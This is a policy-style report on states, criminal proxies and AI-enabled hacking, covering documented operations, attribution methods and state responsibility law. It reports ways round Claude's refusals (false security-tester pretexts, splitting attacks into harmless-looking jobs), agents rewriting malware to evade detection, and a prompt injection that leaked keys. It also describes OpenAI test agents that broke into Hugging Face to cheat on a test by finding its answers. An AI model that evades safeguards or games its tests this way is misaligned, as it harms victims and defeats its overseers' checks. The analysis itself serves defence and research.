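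Weak central control could matter even more. A government can have a principal-agent problem internally as well as with a gang. If an intelligence service shared a model with a gang, the service would get the credit for a successful operation, but the rest of the state would share the harm if the model leaked. The service's leaders may therefore approve a transfer that the president would forbid, and an officer with private ties to the gang may make one without asking anyone.

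An official who sells on the side makes a different calculation, weighing the price against the chance of getting caught and the punishment, and largely ignoring the harm to the state. The case of Peter Williams shows that good pay and a trusted position don't remove the temptation. A buyer might not know or care whether the government had approved the sale.

A state without a frontier model of its own has less to protect. Egloff notes that France could not afford a navy to match England's and made privateers its main weapon at sea. A state that similarly cannot afford to match its rivals' models might steal a foreign company's weights. If the weights leaked, much of the damage would fall on the company and on countries with more to lose from crime, so the state could decide that sharing them with criminals was worth the risk. It would still have reasons for caution, because a leak could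 reveal the theft and other states could use the model against it. A state that can neither steal nor build such a model has nothing to share, but it might ask criminals to get it access to a closed model through illegal resellers.

So a state seems unlikely to deliberately give criminals the weights of its best models, except perhaps when its government is desperate. It would more plausibly give them hosted access, individual exploits, or older or stolen models.

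### Will AI agents replace criminal partners?

If a model can do the work of skilled hackers, a state may not need to hire criminals for their skill. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* explains that in the Chinese campaign Anthropic detected in 2025, the model regularly exaggerated what it had achieved, and the operators still had to check whether stolen passwords worked. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over the Zero Energy test network with no human help. The need for skilled people is therefore shrinking, although they may still matter against an alert opponent.

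Using AI agents instead of criminals would also let a state avoid some of the principal-agent problem. AI agents don't demand a share of the ransom, boast in chats that later leak, or risk arrest by travelling to countries with extradition treaties. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a system in which about 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly 90 AI agents each. An intelligence service that could work at a similar ratio would have far fewer people to recruit and watch. It would still have to make sure that the AI agents did what it wanted, which is not guaranteed either.

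However, criminals have always provided more than skill. A state might still want their servers, hijacked home computers, stolen passwords and cryptocurrency launderers. It might also want a real gang to blame, although an intelligence service could use AI to invent one in much more detail than before.

If criminals' role shifts this way, states will have fewer reasons to give them AI. A money launderer does not need a model that can find zero-days. But better AI could also make more criminals useful as hackers. A gang too unskilled to break into a defence ministry might manage it with a login to a state's model and very little training from its handler. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the state. One with a large, competent hacking service can replace its proxies with AI agents, whereas one with few skilled officers and many friendly gangs may use more proxies than before.

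A state might also share its AI with criminals, whether or not they are useful to it, because its own operations would stand out less if criminals in general had strong AI. Canfil warned in 2016 that investigators who treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state overlook attacks that states have aided or outsourced. This motive is speculative, and a government could get the same result without sharing anything by waiting for open-weight models to improve.

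### Leaks without a decision

All of this concerns transfers that someone in government chooses to make. Criminals could also get a state's AI without any official weighing the gain against the risk. As with earlier hacking tools, a contractor could be careless, an employee could steal it or a hacker could break in.

*Into the Unknown*, by kardamow, attributes a forecast of this kind to Rohozinski and Spirito. They expect state-sponsored groups to refine AI-based hacking techniques over 12 to 18 months. Early versions would then leak through contractors, security conferences and research papers meant to help defenders. Open-source versions would follow, and criminals would turn them into products. The forecast is about techniques and software rather than model weights, which would not appear in a conference paper.

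The risk of losing a model's weights grows with the number of places that hold them. Suppose a state never gives its model to a gang but installs it at 12 agencies and contractors, each with a 5 per cent chance of losing it each year. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 46 per cent, nearly the same as for the three unreliable gangs. The state could reduce this risk by keeping the weights in one place and giving its own staff only remote access, for the same reasons it would prefer to give a gang a login rather than a copy.

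## Has AI capability already moved through these relationships?

No public case shows a state giving an AI capability to criminals, or criminals giving one to a state. In ten well-documented operations since September 2025, attackers instead opened ordinary accounts, stole other people's keys, downloaded published software or ran models on their own machines.

Four of the ten operations involved people with known or suspected ties to a state. Criminals carried out three others and a political activist carried out one, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers in the remaining two. Nearly all the evidence comes from AI developers and security companies, which can see their own services and customers but not a government's private servers.

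### Spies and students with ordinary accounts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is still one of the most detailed accounts of a state's hackers using AI agents. It describes a Chinese campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to the report, the operators got around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing defences, and by using software that broke each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own. Several copies of Claude worked on these jobs at once, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

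The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the speed and volume of the requests, so the figure doesn't measure how well the attacks worked.

These attackers seem to have got their AI much as any customer would, since Anthropic stopped them by banning accounts. Their other tools were mostly free security software. Anthropic found signs that other teams took over the attackers' access to hacked networks, but that is not a transfer of AI, and Anthropic does not call those teams criminals. Lawfare said the campaign looked like an experiment in how AI-assisted hacking could support China's Ministry of State Security. If so, the ministry was trying out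 an American company's product rather than distributing its own.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets fit earlier reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. AI agents checked whether security products could detect the operator's malware. If one could, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until it evaded detection.

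The operator stole mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. To reach travelling officials, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to malicious pages. The only part of its toolkit known to have changed hands was DarkSword, a conventional iPhone exploit chain that several other groups had already used.

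A third group, in the Chinese city of Changsha, used Claude to develop exploits. At least two of its members were undergraduates. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group's agents reverse-engineered the software of security products and network devices, guessed where flaws might be, wrote exploits, and tested them on copies in a lab, revising them until they worked. One of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also targeted about 50 organisations and used 13 agents to collect public material on a schedule, including American military documents.

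Anthropic calls this an espionage operation, and the material the agents collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic names no government customer, and the choice of victims fits poorly with state direction. Although the agents scouted foreign governments, the members did their hands-on hacking only against victims in China, and a state that shelters hackers expects them to avoid domestic targets.

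The Changsha case suggests how the products of AI could reach a state through China's contractor market. A student with a private collection of exploits could sell them to a contractor or take them to a new job, and a ministry that buys from that contractor might never know that a model had found the flaws. Anthropic does not report any such sale.

Even a proxy with a powerful patron may get AI by opening its own account. Anthropic removed a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who was producing pro-Russian material for a local radio station. The company linked the user to the Wagner mercenary group's influence branch. Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over that branch in late 2023. The case involved propaganda rather than hacking, so it is weak evidence of how the service would share a more dangerous capability.

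### Criminals who steal their AI

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victims pay. Anthropic found several of its suspected affiliates using Claude at nearly every stage of their attacks. One used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login tokens for the systems of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

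When the affiliates found a victim's AI keys, they sometimes switched their attacks to those keys. The victim then paid for the computing, and the requests seemed to come from a legitimate customer. A French-speaking activist ran an entire month-long campaign this way in spring 2026 and got into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. Neither the affiliates nor the activist needed a state to supply them with a model.

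Anthropic says another criminal sought access to a Claude model that the company had not yet released. This Russian speaker had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial companies. The criminal planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then revealed the vendor's keys for several AI services. Attacks on about 30 AI companies followed in roughly four days. Anthropic says the criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model, and all of them failed.

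This is the best public evidence that criminals want restricted models and will work to get them. It also shows a limit of ordinary theft, since stolen keys gave this person access to models already on sale but not to the restricted one. A state with better spies might have obtained it, and a criminal who had tried this hard would be eager to buy it.

Resellers supply criminals too, although none of the ten operations clearly depended on one. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap Claude access, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' real Claude logins to sell to other resellers. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that, according to Google, underground prices for stolen AI accounts and keys more than doubled in 2026. The size of that increase probably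 means criminals cannot easily get all the access they want.

Apart from one case of illicit distillation, the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its Fable or Mythos-class models. This suggests that the criminals and spies Anthropic caught were not relying on its most dangerous models. But the report covers only misuse the company detected on its own service, and Fable 5 had been on general sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

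### Frameworks that anyone can download

In November 2026, Google reported what it believes was the first cyber-attack that AI ran without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which the researchers call exploit_agent. The system compares widely used software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and uses it on victims who have not installed the update. It combines frontier models with local models that run on the attackers' own machines. The attackers could have downloaded open-weight models to run locally, so the local models are not evidence that they stole weights.

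Google did not name a group or a state. It concluded from comments in the hackers' code that they spoke Russian, but this does not show that they worked for Russia. Data on their server suggested that they were targeting French media, entertainment and education websites. One of their scripts deleted backdoors that rival attackers had left on the same machines. This might suggest criminals competing for victims, but spies could also want sole control of a hacked server.

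Google also saw attackers use two published frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. A group linked to China was building its own framework, probably for spying. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) notes that just two months earlier, the company had described only the more advanced attackers as beginning to move from simple prompts to AI agents.

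More automation did not always produce better attacks. After two flaws in the programming language PHP became public on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work and AI had probably written them. But Google counted 22 zero-days in use in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the count alone doesn't show that.

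ARTEX, another published framework, kept spreading after GitHub, its main source, stopped hosting it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 internet addresses with an exposed ARTEX control panel, nine in ten of which first appeared after the removal. This shows that people could still easily get the software, but the total is not a count of attackers, because some addresses probably belong to researchers or legitimate testers and one person can use several.

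Shared software can also look like a sign of a relationship. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that a campaign involving Taiwan and a separate Chinese-speaking individual used the same agent framework. The overlap would suggest contact or a common supplier if the framework were private, but it is very weak evidence of either if both could have downloaded it.

### CyberStrikeAI and its developer

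CyberStrikeAI is the closest public case to an AI tool passing from people with ties to a state to a criminal. It connects more than 100 existing security tools to an AI system that decides how to use them. A developer in China who goes by Ed1s0nZ first put it on GitHub on 8 November 2025.

A few months later, Amazon detected an attacker using Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek to break into FortiGate firewalls, over 600 of them in 55 countries according to The Hacker News (2026). Amazon described the attacker as Russian-speaking and financially motivated. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, then reported in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that it had found CyberStrikeAI running on a server Amazon had connected with the attacks. It also judged that CyberStrikeAI's developer "has some ties to the Chinese government".

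It gives two main reasons. In December 2025, Ed1s0nZ submitted CyberStrikeAI to a project run by Knownsec, a Chinese security company that reportedly works for the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces. In January 2026, Ed1s0nZ's profile mentioned an award from a national software-flaw database that the ministry oversees. The developer later deleted the reference, which Team Cymru interprets as an attempt to hide the connection.

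Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. Knownsec's project promotes open-source security tools, so a developer might well submit one to gain users. Many researchers report flaws to the national database, and the award was for 2024, before CyberStrikeAI was public. Someone might also delete a line from a profile because foreign investigators had taken an interest. Together, the facts show that Ed1s0nZ was active in circles where the ministry recruits and buys, but not that anyone in government commissioned the tool, paid for it or had it before the public did.

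The bigger problem for any theory of a hand-over is that anyone could download CyberStrikeAI, so the attacker did not need to know Ed1s0nZ or any Chinese official. Between 20 January and 26 February 2026, Team Cymru saw it on 21 servers, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. This suggests the tool spread mostly among Chinese speakers, as one would expect from its origin.

A state could in theory encourage developers to publish such tools so that widespread criminal use would make its own operations harder to notice. There is no evidence that China did this. Publishing the tool would also have been an odd way to help selected partners, because China's rivals and people attacking Chinese companies could download it too.

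ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI towards the end of September 2026. In November, ThreatBook ended the open-source version because attackers were abusing it, and the company now offers a "Pro" version instead. Independent copies of the open-source version are still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026).

Microsoft's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the most detailed description of the tool in use. It examines an attack on an unnamed internet provider. About seven minutes after the first command that investigators recovered, the attacker was reading subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). The attacker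 also put backdoors on three more servers within 13 minutes. When a login or network route failed, the attacker tried another, and when a direct connection to the outside failed, the attacker built a relay inside the provider's network.

The hacked machines were communicating with a server that hosted a CyberStrikeAI control panel. Microsoft says this links the attack to the tool but does not show which steps were taken by the AI and which by a person. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), Microsoft saw the same habits in seven other break-ins, whose victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two universities. Some of these networks would interest a spy and others an extortionist. The attacker has since replaced CyberStrikeAI on the same server with a modified copy of ARTEX, which shows that losing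 one framework does little to hinder an attacker.

| Operation | Attackers | Source of the model | Source of the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on about 30 targets, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude accounts | Their own, using free tools |
| Spying on Ukraine and its partners | Suspected Russian state hackers | Claude accounts | Their own |
| Exploit workshop in Changsha | Students and others; customer unknown | Claude accounts | Their own |
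| Radio propaganda in Central Africa | Russian state-linked operator | Claude account | Not known to have used one |
| Data theft and extortion | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude accounts, stolen keys | Mostly their own |
| Attacks on about 30 AI companies | Russian-speaking criminal | Own and stolen keys | Published |
| Attacks on European political groups | French-speaking activist | Stolen keys | Published |
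| FortiGate break-ins | Russian-speaking criminal | Claude and DeepSeek | CyberStrikeAI, among other tools |
| exploit_agent | Unidentified Russian speakers | Frontier and locally run models | Apparently their own |
| Internet provider | Unidentified | Unknown | CyberStrikeAI, later ARTEX |

### What criminals say about AI

The cases in the table are a poor guide to how typical criminals use AI, because companies publish the ones that stand out. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (February 2026) looks at ordinary discussion, sorting by theme more than 160 cybercrime forum conversations that a threat-intelligence platform gathered over seven months. The criminals were curious about both legal AI products and ones made for crime, and some were trying to misuse legal products or build criminal ones. But they doubted that the tools worked well, and worried about what AI would do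 to their business and whether using it would expose them.

People on forums may boast or repeat rumours, and a skilled gang has little reason to explain its methods to strangers. A gang with a patron in an intelligence service would have even less reason to mention that patron. The conversations also predate Mythos Preview and the wave of attacks with agent frameworks in autumn 2026, so some of the doubts may be out of date. The study is useful evidence that many criminals were still experimenting with AI at the time, but it offers almost no evidence about secret help from a state.

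Anthropic has separately analysed 832 accounts that it banned. A sample of that size is less likely than a few case studies to reflect only the most dramatic attacks, but it includes only people whom Anthropic caught, on a service where the company can read their requests. Anyone using a state's private model would be missing.

### Do states add anything?

A sceptic could argue that states and their proxies hardly matter here, because AI capability spreads quickly without them. A state may not have to do anything for a gang it favours to get AI. The best open-weight models were only four to five months behind closed ones on the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks. Free frameworks stay available despite attempts to remove them, and criminals can steal keys from careless companies. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat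 intelligence group, says that all threat actors now use AI "in some capacity".

The ten operations mostly support the sceptic. Anthropic found that a lone activist, an extortion crew and a state's spies worked in much the same way, using AI agents for jobs that used to take a team. It concluded that state hackers now differ from criminals more in intent than in sophistication.

But the sceptical argument mainly concerns capabilities that are already common. Anthropic notes that none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. Attackers used stolen passwords, known flaws and phishing, but worked faster and against more victims. Open models are weaker in long attacks, so a state's best model might let a gang do things that no downloadable model can yet do.

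Commercial access is also less dependable than a login to a state's own server. In each of its cases, Anthropic stopped the activity on its own service and shared intelligence with the authorities and others where it thought appropriate. The criminal who spent so much effort on an unreleased Claude model evidently thought the models on sale were not good enough.

Even without supplying AI, a state can make widely available tools more dangerous by sheltering the criminals who use them. Google's researchers found that automated attacks give up stealth for speed and leave a lot of evidence behind. That evidence is a serious drawback for a criminal in a country that cooperates with foreign police, but much less of one in a safe haven, where identification rarely leads to arrest. In the near term, the protection that Russia already gives some gangs may therefore help them more than a better model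 would.

The sceptic is therefore probably right that most AI-assisted crime today would look much the same if no state worked with criminals. The argument is weaker for the newest models, in the months before similar models are available elsewhere.

### How long is a restricted model worth stealing?

Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long that period lasts. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, because of its hacking ability. On 9 June the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general sale, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model.

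The value of a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have fallen in stages. For the first two months, the thief would have had abilities that almost nobody else could get. After 9 June, any customer could use a similar model for most purposes, so the stolen copy's main advantage would have been that it lacked Fable's safeguards. That advantage would last until someone published an open-weight model equally good at hacking. The table uses the AI Security Institute's two estimates of how far open models trail closed ones.

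| From | What anyone could get | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Nothing similar | Abilities that few others have |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5, with safeguards | The same abilities without the safeguards |
| August–September 2026, if open models trail by four to five months | A free model of similar ability | Very little |
| October 2026–February 2027, if they trail by six to ten months | A free model of similar ability | Very little |

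On these assumptions, Mythos Preview would have been well worth stealing for two months and somewhat worth stealing for another two to eight months. These periods are only illustrative, because the institute's estimates may not hold for a jump in capability as large as Mythos Preview's. If open models took a year to match it, the second period would last until April 2027.

A window of a few months leaves little time for a slow chain of resales. Coruna took about ten months to get from its first known user to its third. At that speed, a stolen copy of Mythos Preview would have reached the last buyer around February 2027, when the buyer might have been able to download an equally good model. A direct transfer of the file could take only a day or two, and a close relationship between a service and a gang could make one easier to arrange because the two already know and partly trust each other.

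The window also reopens whenever a developer releases a much better model. By December 2026, a criminal would have preferred GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards to an eight-month-old Mythos Preview. A single stolen model therefore loses value quickly, but a spy who can keep stealing new ones, or a state that trains its own, could always have something to offer that the gang cannot download. There is also demand for such models, since some people have already used Mythos without authorisation.

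### What a real hand-over would look like

The best evidence of a hand-over would be a message or payment linking a gang's AI to an officer, together with a model the gang could not have got elsewhere.

AI agents may also leave a new kind of evidence. The Changsha group's agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, and the suspected Russian spies wrote reusable instructions for each part of their work. If police found a spy service's private instructions on a gang's computer, the match would be hard to explain as coincidence. The evidence would be stronger if the files named the service's targets or were on the gang's computer before anyone else had seen them.

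A shared account would be easier to find but harder to interpret. Suppose one Claude account was used both to search for military secrets and to write ransom notes. It could belong to an intelligence service that had lent its login to a gang, a spy earning extra money on the side, or a reseller whose customers didn't know each other. Investigators would need to know who paid for the account and whether its users shared servers, files or victims.

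Outsiders could miss even a large transfer of AI capability from a state to a gang. An AI developer can monitor only its own service, so if a gang switched to a state's private model, the developer might notice at most that a customer had stopped logging in. The gang's victims would see faster attacks, but they would see the same if the gang had downloaded a new open-weight model. If the state lent the gang a stolen API key, the requests would appear to come from the company that owned it. An intelligence agency that discovered the arrangement might keep quiet to protect its source.

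Public proof also tends to come years later. The Yahoo charges and Peter Williams's guilty plea each came more than three years after the first contact between the two sides. If a state had given a gang an AI model in the summer of 2026, the public might not find out until 2029.

The lack of known cases is better evidence against some kinds of transfer than others. If states often shared commercial AI accounts with criminals, developers would probably have caught a few by now, since they study the accounts they ban and have already exposed both spies and gangs. But developers would have little chance of seeing a state give a gang copied model weights or a login to a server the state runs, so the lack of reports from them is very weak evidence about whether this has happened.

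## How does AI change attribution?

To show that a state gave a gang its AI, investigators must first establish who carried out an attack (technical attribution). A government then decides whether to name the culprit publicly (political attribution), and lawyers assess which state, if any, is responsible for the attack under international law (legal attribution). AI mainly affects technical attribution, but the other two depend on it.

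Attribution is slow even without AI. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, explains that one well-supported report takes an analyst weeks. The analyst has to compare technical traces with leaks, language and political context, and consider that attackers may have planted false clues or borrowed other groups' tools.

### What investigators look for

Infrastructure means the servers, web addresses and accounts that an attack passes through. If a server appeared in an earlier attack by a known group, that group becomes a suspect. Proxies weakened this clue long before AI did. SWP describes how Chinese contractors send attacks through hijacked equipment belonging to organisations in other countries. When the Russian military hackers known as Void Blizzard log in with passwords bought from criminals, Dutch intelligence finds it hard to tell them from other Russian groups.

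AI makes infrastructure easier to replace, so attackers have less reason to reuse it. According to Anthropic, the suspected Russian spies it caught in 2026 used AI to choose and register web addresses and to set up the machines behind them. Attackers still make mistakes. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server used to prepare attacks, and ran a shop for stolen payment cards on a web address that imitated the French police.

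Similar code suggests a common author, or at least a common supplier. But the author and the user may be different people if a state borrows criminal software, as Russian military intelligence did when it built NotPetya around the encryption code of existing ransomware. AI makes code similarity even less reliable as evidence, since agents can rewrite malware until it no longer resembles the previous version. Google concluded from the language of the programmer's comments that the exploit_agent attackers spoke Russian, but comments are also easier to fake now that a model can write them fluently in almost any language.

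Habits are the techniques a group prefers. Analysts compare them with public profiles, especially those in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques and the groups known to use them. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could imitate these profiles. The study gave Claude Opus 4.6 the profiles of five state groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean) and had it attack simulated networks defended by AI.

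All 20 runs began with the same three techniques: scanning for machines, listing the services on them and guessing passwords. The attacks differed only later, on the easier of the two networks, where the attackers won all ten runs. There, the share of techniques that were in the profile of the group they were imitating ranged from 55 per cent for North Korea's Lazarus Group to 80 per cent for APT29, also known as Midnight Blizzard.

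Balassone and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that anyone with a good model could plausibly pass for a state group. The AI attackers used at most about a third of the relevant techniques in any group's profile. None of them wrote custom malware, encrypted their control channels or covered their tracks, as some of the real groups do. In eight of the ten successful runs, they took over the defenders' management software, a technique in none of the profiles. An analyst might therefore suspect an AI agent rather than a Russian or North Korean state group, but still wouldn't know whose agent it was. A human operator could add the missing details. The experiments used only one attacking model and mainly one agent framework, so other combinations may leave different traces.

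The choice of victims is harder to fake, because spies have to go after what they want. The suspected Russian spies copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and spent days taking apart the software of a drone's vision system. That information is more useful to an army than to an extortionist. The choice of victims is a less reliable clue when proxies hack for themselves as well as for the state. AI could make it even less reliable by letting an attacker hide one important victim among hundreds of others with little extra effort.

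Money is often easier to follow when a proxy is involved, because criminals want to get paid and many cryptocurrency payments leave a public record. The Iranian hackers who worked with ransomware gangs feared that their own government would notice their payments. But a state that offers a gang only protection in return for its work leaves no payment to trace. AI affects the money trail less than it affects the other clues. It may even add payments to trace, since someone has to pay for the AI accounts or processors unless the attackers steal them.

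Human sources, such as informants, leaked chats and hackers who talk after an arrest, can reveal orders that no server would record. Proxies produce many of these sources because criminals boast, quarrel and travel. AI could slowly reduce their number, since an officer who uses a hundred AI agents to do the work of a ten-person crew would be the only person who might talk.

Analysts become more confident when several clues agree, but this is justified only if the clues are independent. A single instruction telling an AI to imitate the Lazarus Group could change the code, the habits and even the choice of victims together, so three matching clues might be little better evidence than one.

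### Why skill no longer identifies a state

Analysts have also treated skill as a clue to who carried out an attack, because few groups outside governments could find unknown flaws, build custom tools and keep a team working for months. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". The lone activist who attacked European political groups, for example, used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and broke into at least four sites using that exploit. Investigators might once have taken a private exploit like this as a sign of a well-funded team.

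If AI helps criminals carry out more highly skilled attacks, skill becomes weaker evidence that a state is responsible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that a state is behind an attack, and then learns that the attack was highly skilled. If 60 per cent of state attacks and 5 per cent of criminal attacks are that skilled, the chance rises to 75 per cent. If AI raises the criminal share to 50 per cent, the chance rises only to 23 per cent, so the attack's skill barely changes the analyst's estimate.

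The result depends on how many criminals have improved. Anthropic's cases don't establish this because they are the most notable ones it found, not a sample of ordinary crime. If only 10 per cent of criminal attacks were highly skilled, the chance that a state was behind the attack in the example would still be 60 per cent. The cases therefore show that analysts can no longer treat skill as proof of state involvement, but not that skill is useless as evidence.

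The skill of an attack may also help identify the attacker if no public model could have managed it. That would narrow the suspects to those with access to a better model, but they would include AI companies and anyone who had stolen from them, as well as states.

Intent may still separate state hackers from criminals, as Anthropic argues, but this doesn't help victims much because they have to guess intent from what the attackers did. For example, ransomware can be a cover for spying, as it may have been in the Sichuan Silence case.

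### What a model's developer can see

AI also creates new evidence. Attackers who use a hosted model have to tell it what they want, so the developer may have a record of their plans in their own words, along with the account they used, when they used it, and the stolen material they asked the model to sort. Conventional hacking tools leave no comparable record with an outside company. Such records allowed Anthropic to learn that one of the suspected Russian spies called himself "JackPoterz", and that a member of the Changsha group was looking for a hacking job.

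*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attribution gap between the victim of an attack and the developer of the AI model used in it. The victim has a record of the attack but usually doesn't know which company's model was involved. The developer has the account records but doesn't know which of its many sessions caused the harm.

The researchers propose to close the gap with planted markers. An investigator puts distinctive text, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the text to its model, and the model's developer searches its records for the code within a short period. A careful attacker could filter or reword the text first, so the researchers also designed markers from content the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's particular combination of subject and layout. Removing these would make the agent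 worse at its task. In their tests, plain markers worked almost perfectly against operators who were not trying to hide, and the harder-to-remove markers survived attempts at evasion.

A match identifies an account, which may belong to a reseller or to the victim of a key theft rather than to the attacker. Even the attacker's own account may lead only to a contractor. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency and saw signs that one or more of the agency's customers had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. It could not confirm who the customers were and found no evidence that a government was directing the work. A state that hires a gang through an intermediary could stay hidden in the same way.

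Developers also benefit from outside help. Anthropic found the Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates the mercenaries. The group's reporting independently confirmed who was involved.

This evidence is unavailable when attackers run their own copy of a model, because no outside company records their requests. Chocron and colleagues exclude such cases from their method, although it covers open-weight models run on a commercial hosting service. Police could seize the machines and look for saved prompts, but not in a country that refuses to cooperate. If a state hosts the model for a gang, the state controls the records. A state that gives a gang the weights or a private login therefore also deprives investigators of what would have been the best new evidence of the gang's activity.

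### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an intrusion at the model-sharing site Hugging Face tested how much a technically capable victim could work out alone. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from start to finish. The company had seen many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived computing environments, and it thought the agent framework was based on one made for security research.

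The company's own AI agents helped it get that far by analysing more than 17,000 recorded events and separating real damage from decoys, in hours rather than days. The company ran the agents on an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and had blocked its requests.

The models used in the attack were OpenAI's own, running in an internal test for which the company had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved and suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

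OpenAI did not know this at first either. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, it began investigating after a security alert about unusual activity on its own network. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion.

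Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face also said that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI (2026) publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

Conventional evidence therefore solved the case: matching passwords, a server name and a shared account. Hugging Face had some of this evidence too, but a server name alone would have been ambiguous, because attackers often work through other victims' machines and can plant a name to mislead investigators. The match became convincing once both companies compared their evidence.

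The motive would have been even harder to guess. The agents had stolen credentials, copied private data and found previously unknown flaws, which could easily have looked like espionage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers, and that no person had directed the intrusion. Much of the evidence for this came from records of the models' reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have. OpenAI had an interest in how people understood its models' behaviour, so it helps that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated that behaviour and published their own report.

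The attack was attributed just five days after Hugging Face's disclosure because the responsible organisation investigated, found that it was responsible and admitted it. A government whose agents had carried out the same attack could have said nothing. The incident also raises a possibility that investigators rarely had to consider before, which is that nobody ordered the attack.

AI may still make attribution easier overall. *Rising From the Ashes* argues that agents could collect and compare evidence for many more incidents at a fraction of today's cost. *AURA* (2025) describes one such system, in which several agents search past threat reports, suggest a culprit and show their evidence. But Balassone and colleagues cite research in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions. A system that relies on past reports could also be easy to fool, since an attacker's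 agent can read many of the same reports and imitate the groups they describe.

### When does a state answer for a proxy?

Identifying the hacker does not settle whether a state is legally responsible. The main rules are in the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as a statement of existing law.

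A state answers for its own officials under Article 4, so if an officer of Russian military intelligence hacks a ministry as part of the job, the act is Russia's. Under Article 8, the conduct of people outside the government counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Those instructions, or that direction or control, must relate to the specific conduct, so a generally friendly relationship is not enough.

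In 1986, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, set a demanding test for control. Nicaragua had sued the United States over the contras, a rebel group. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped them choose targets and plan operations, but the court held that this did not make their abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

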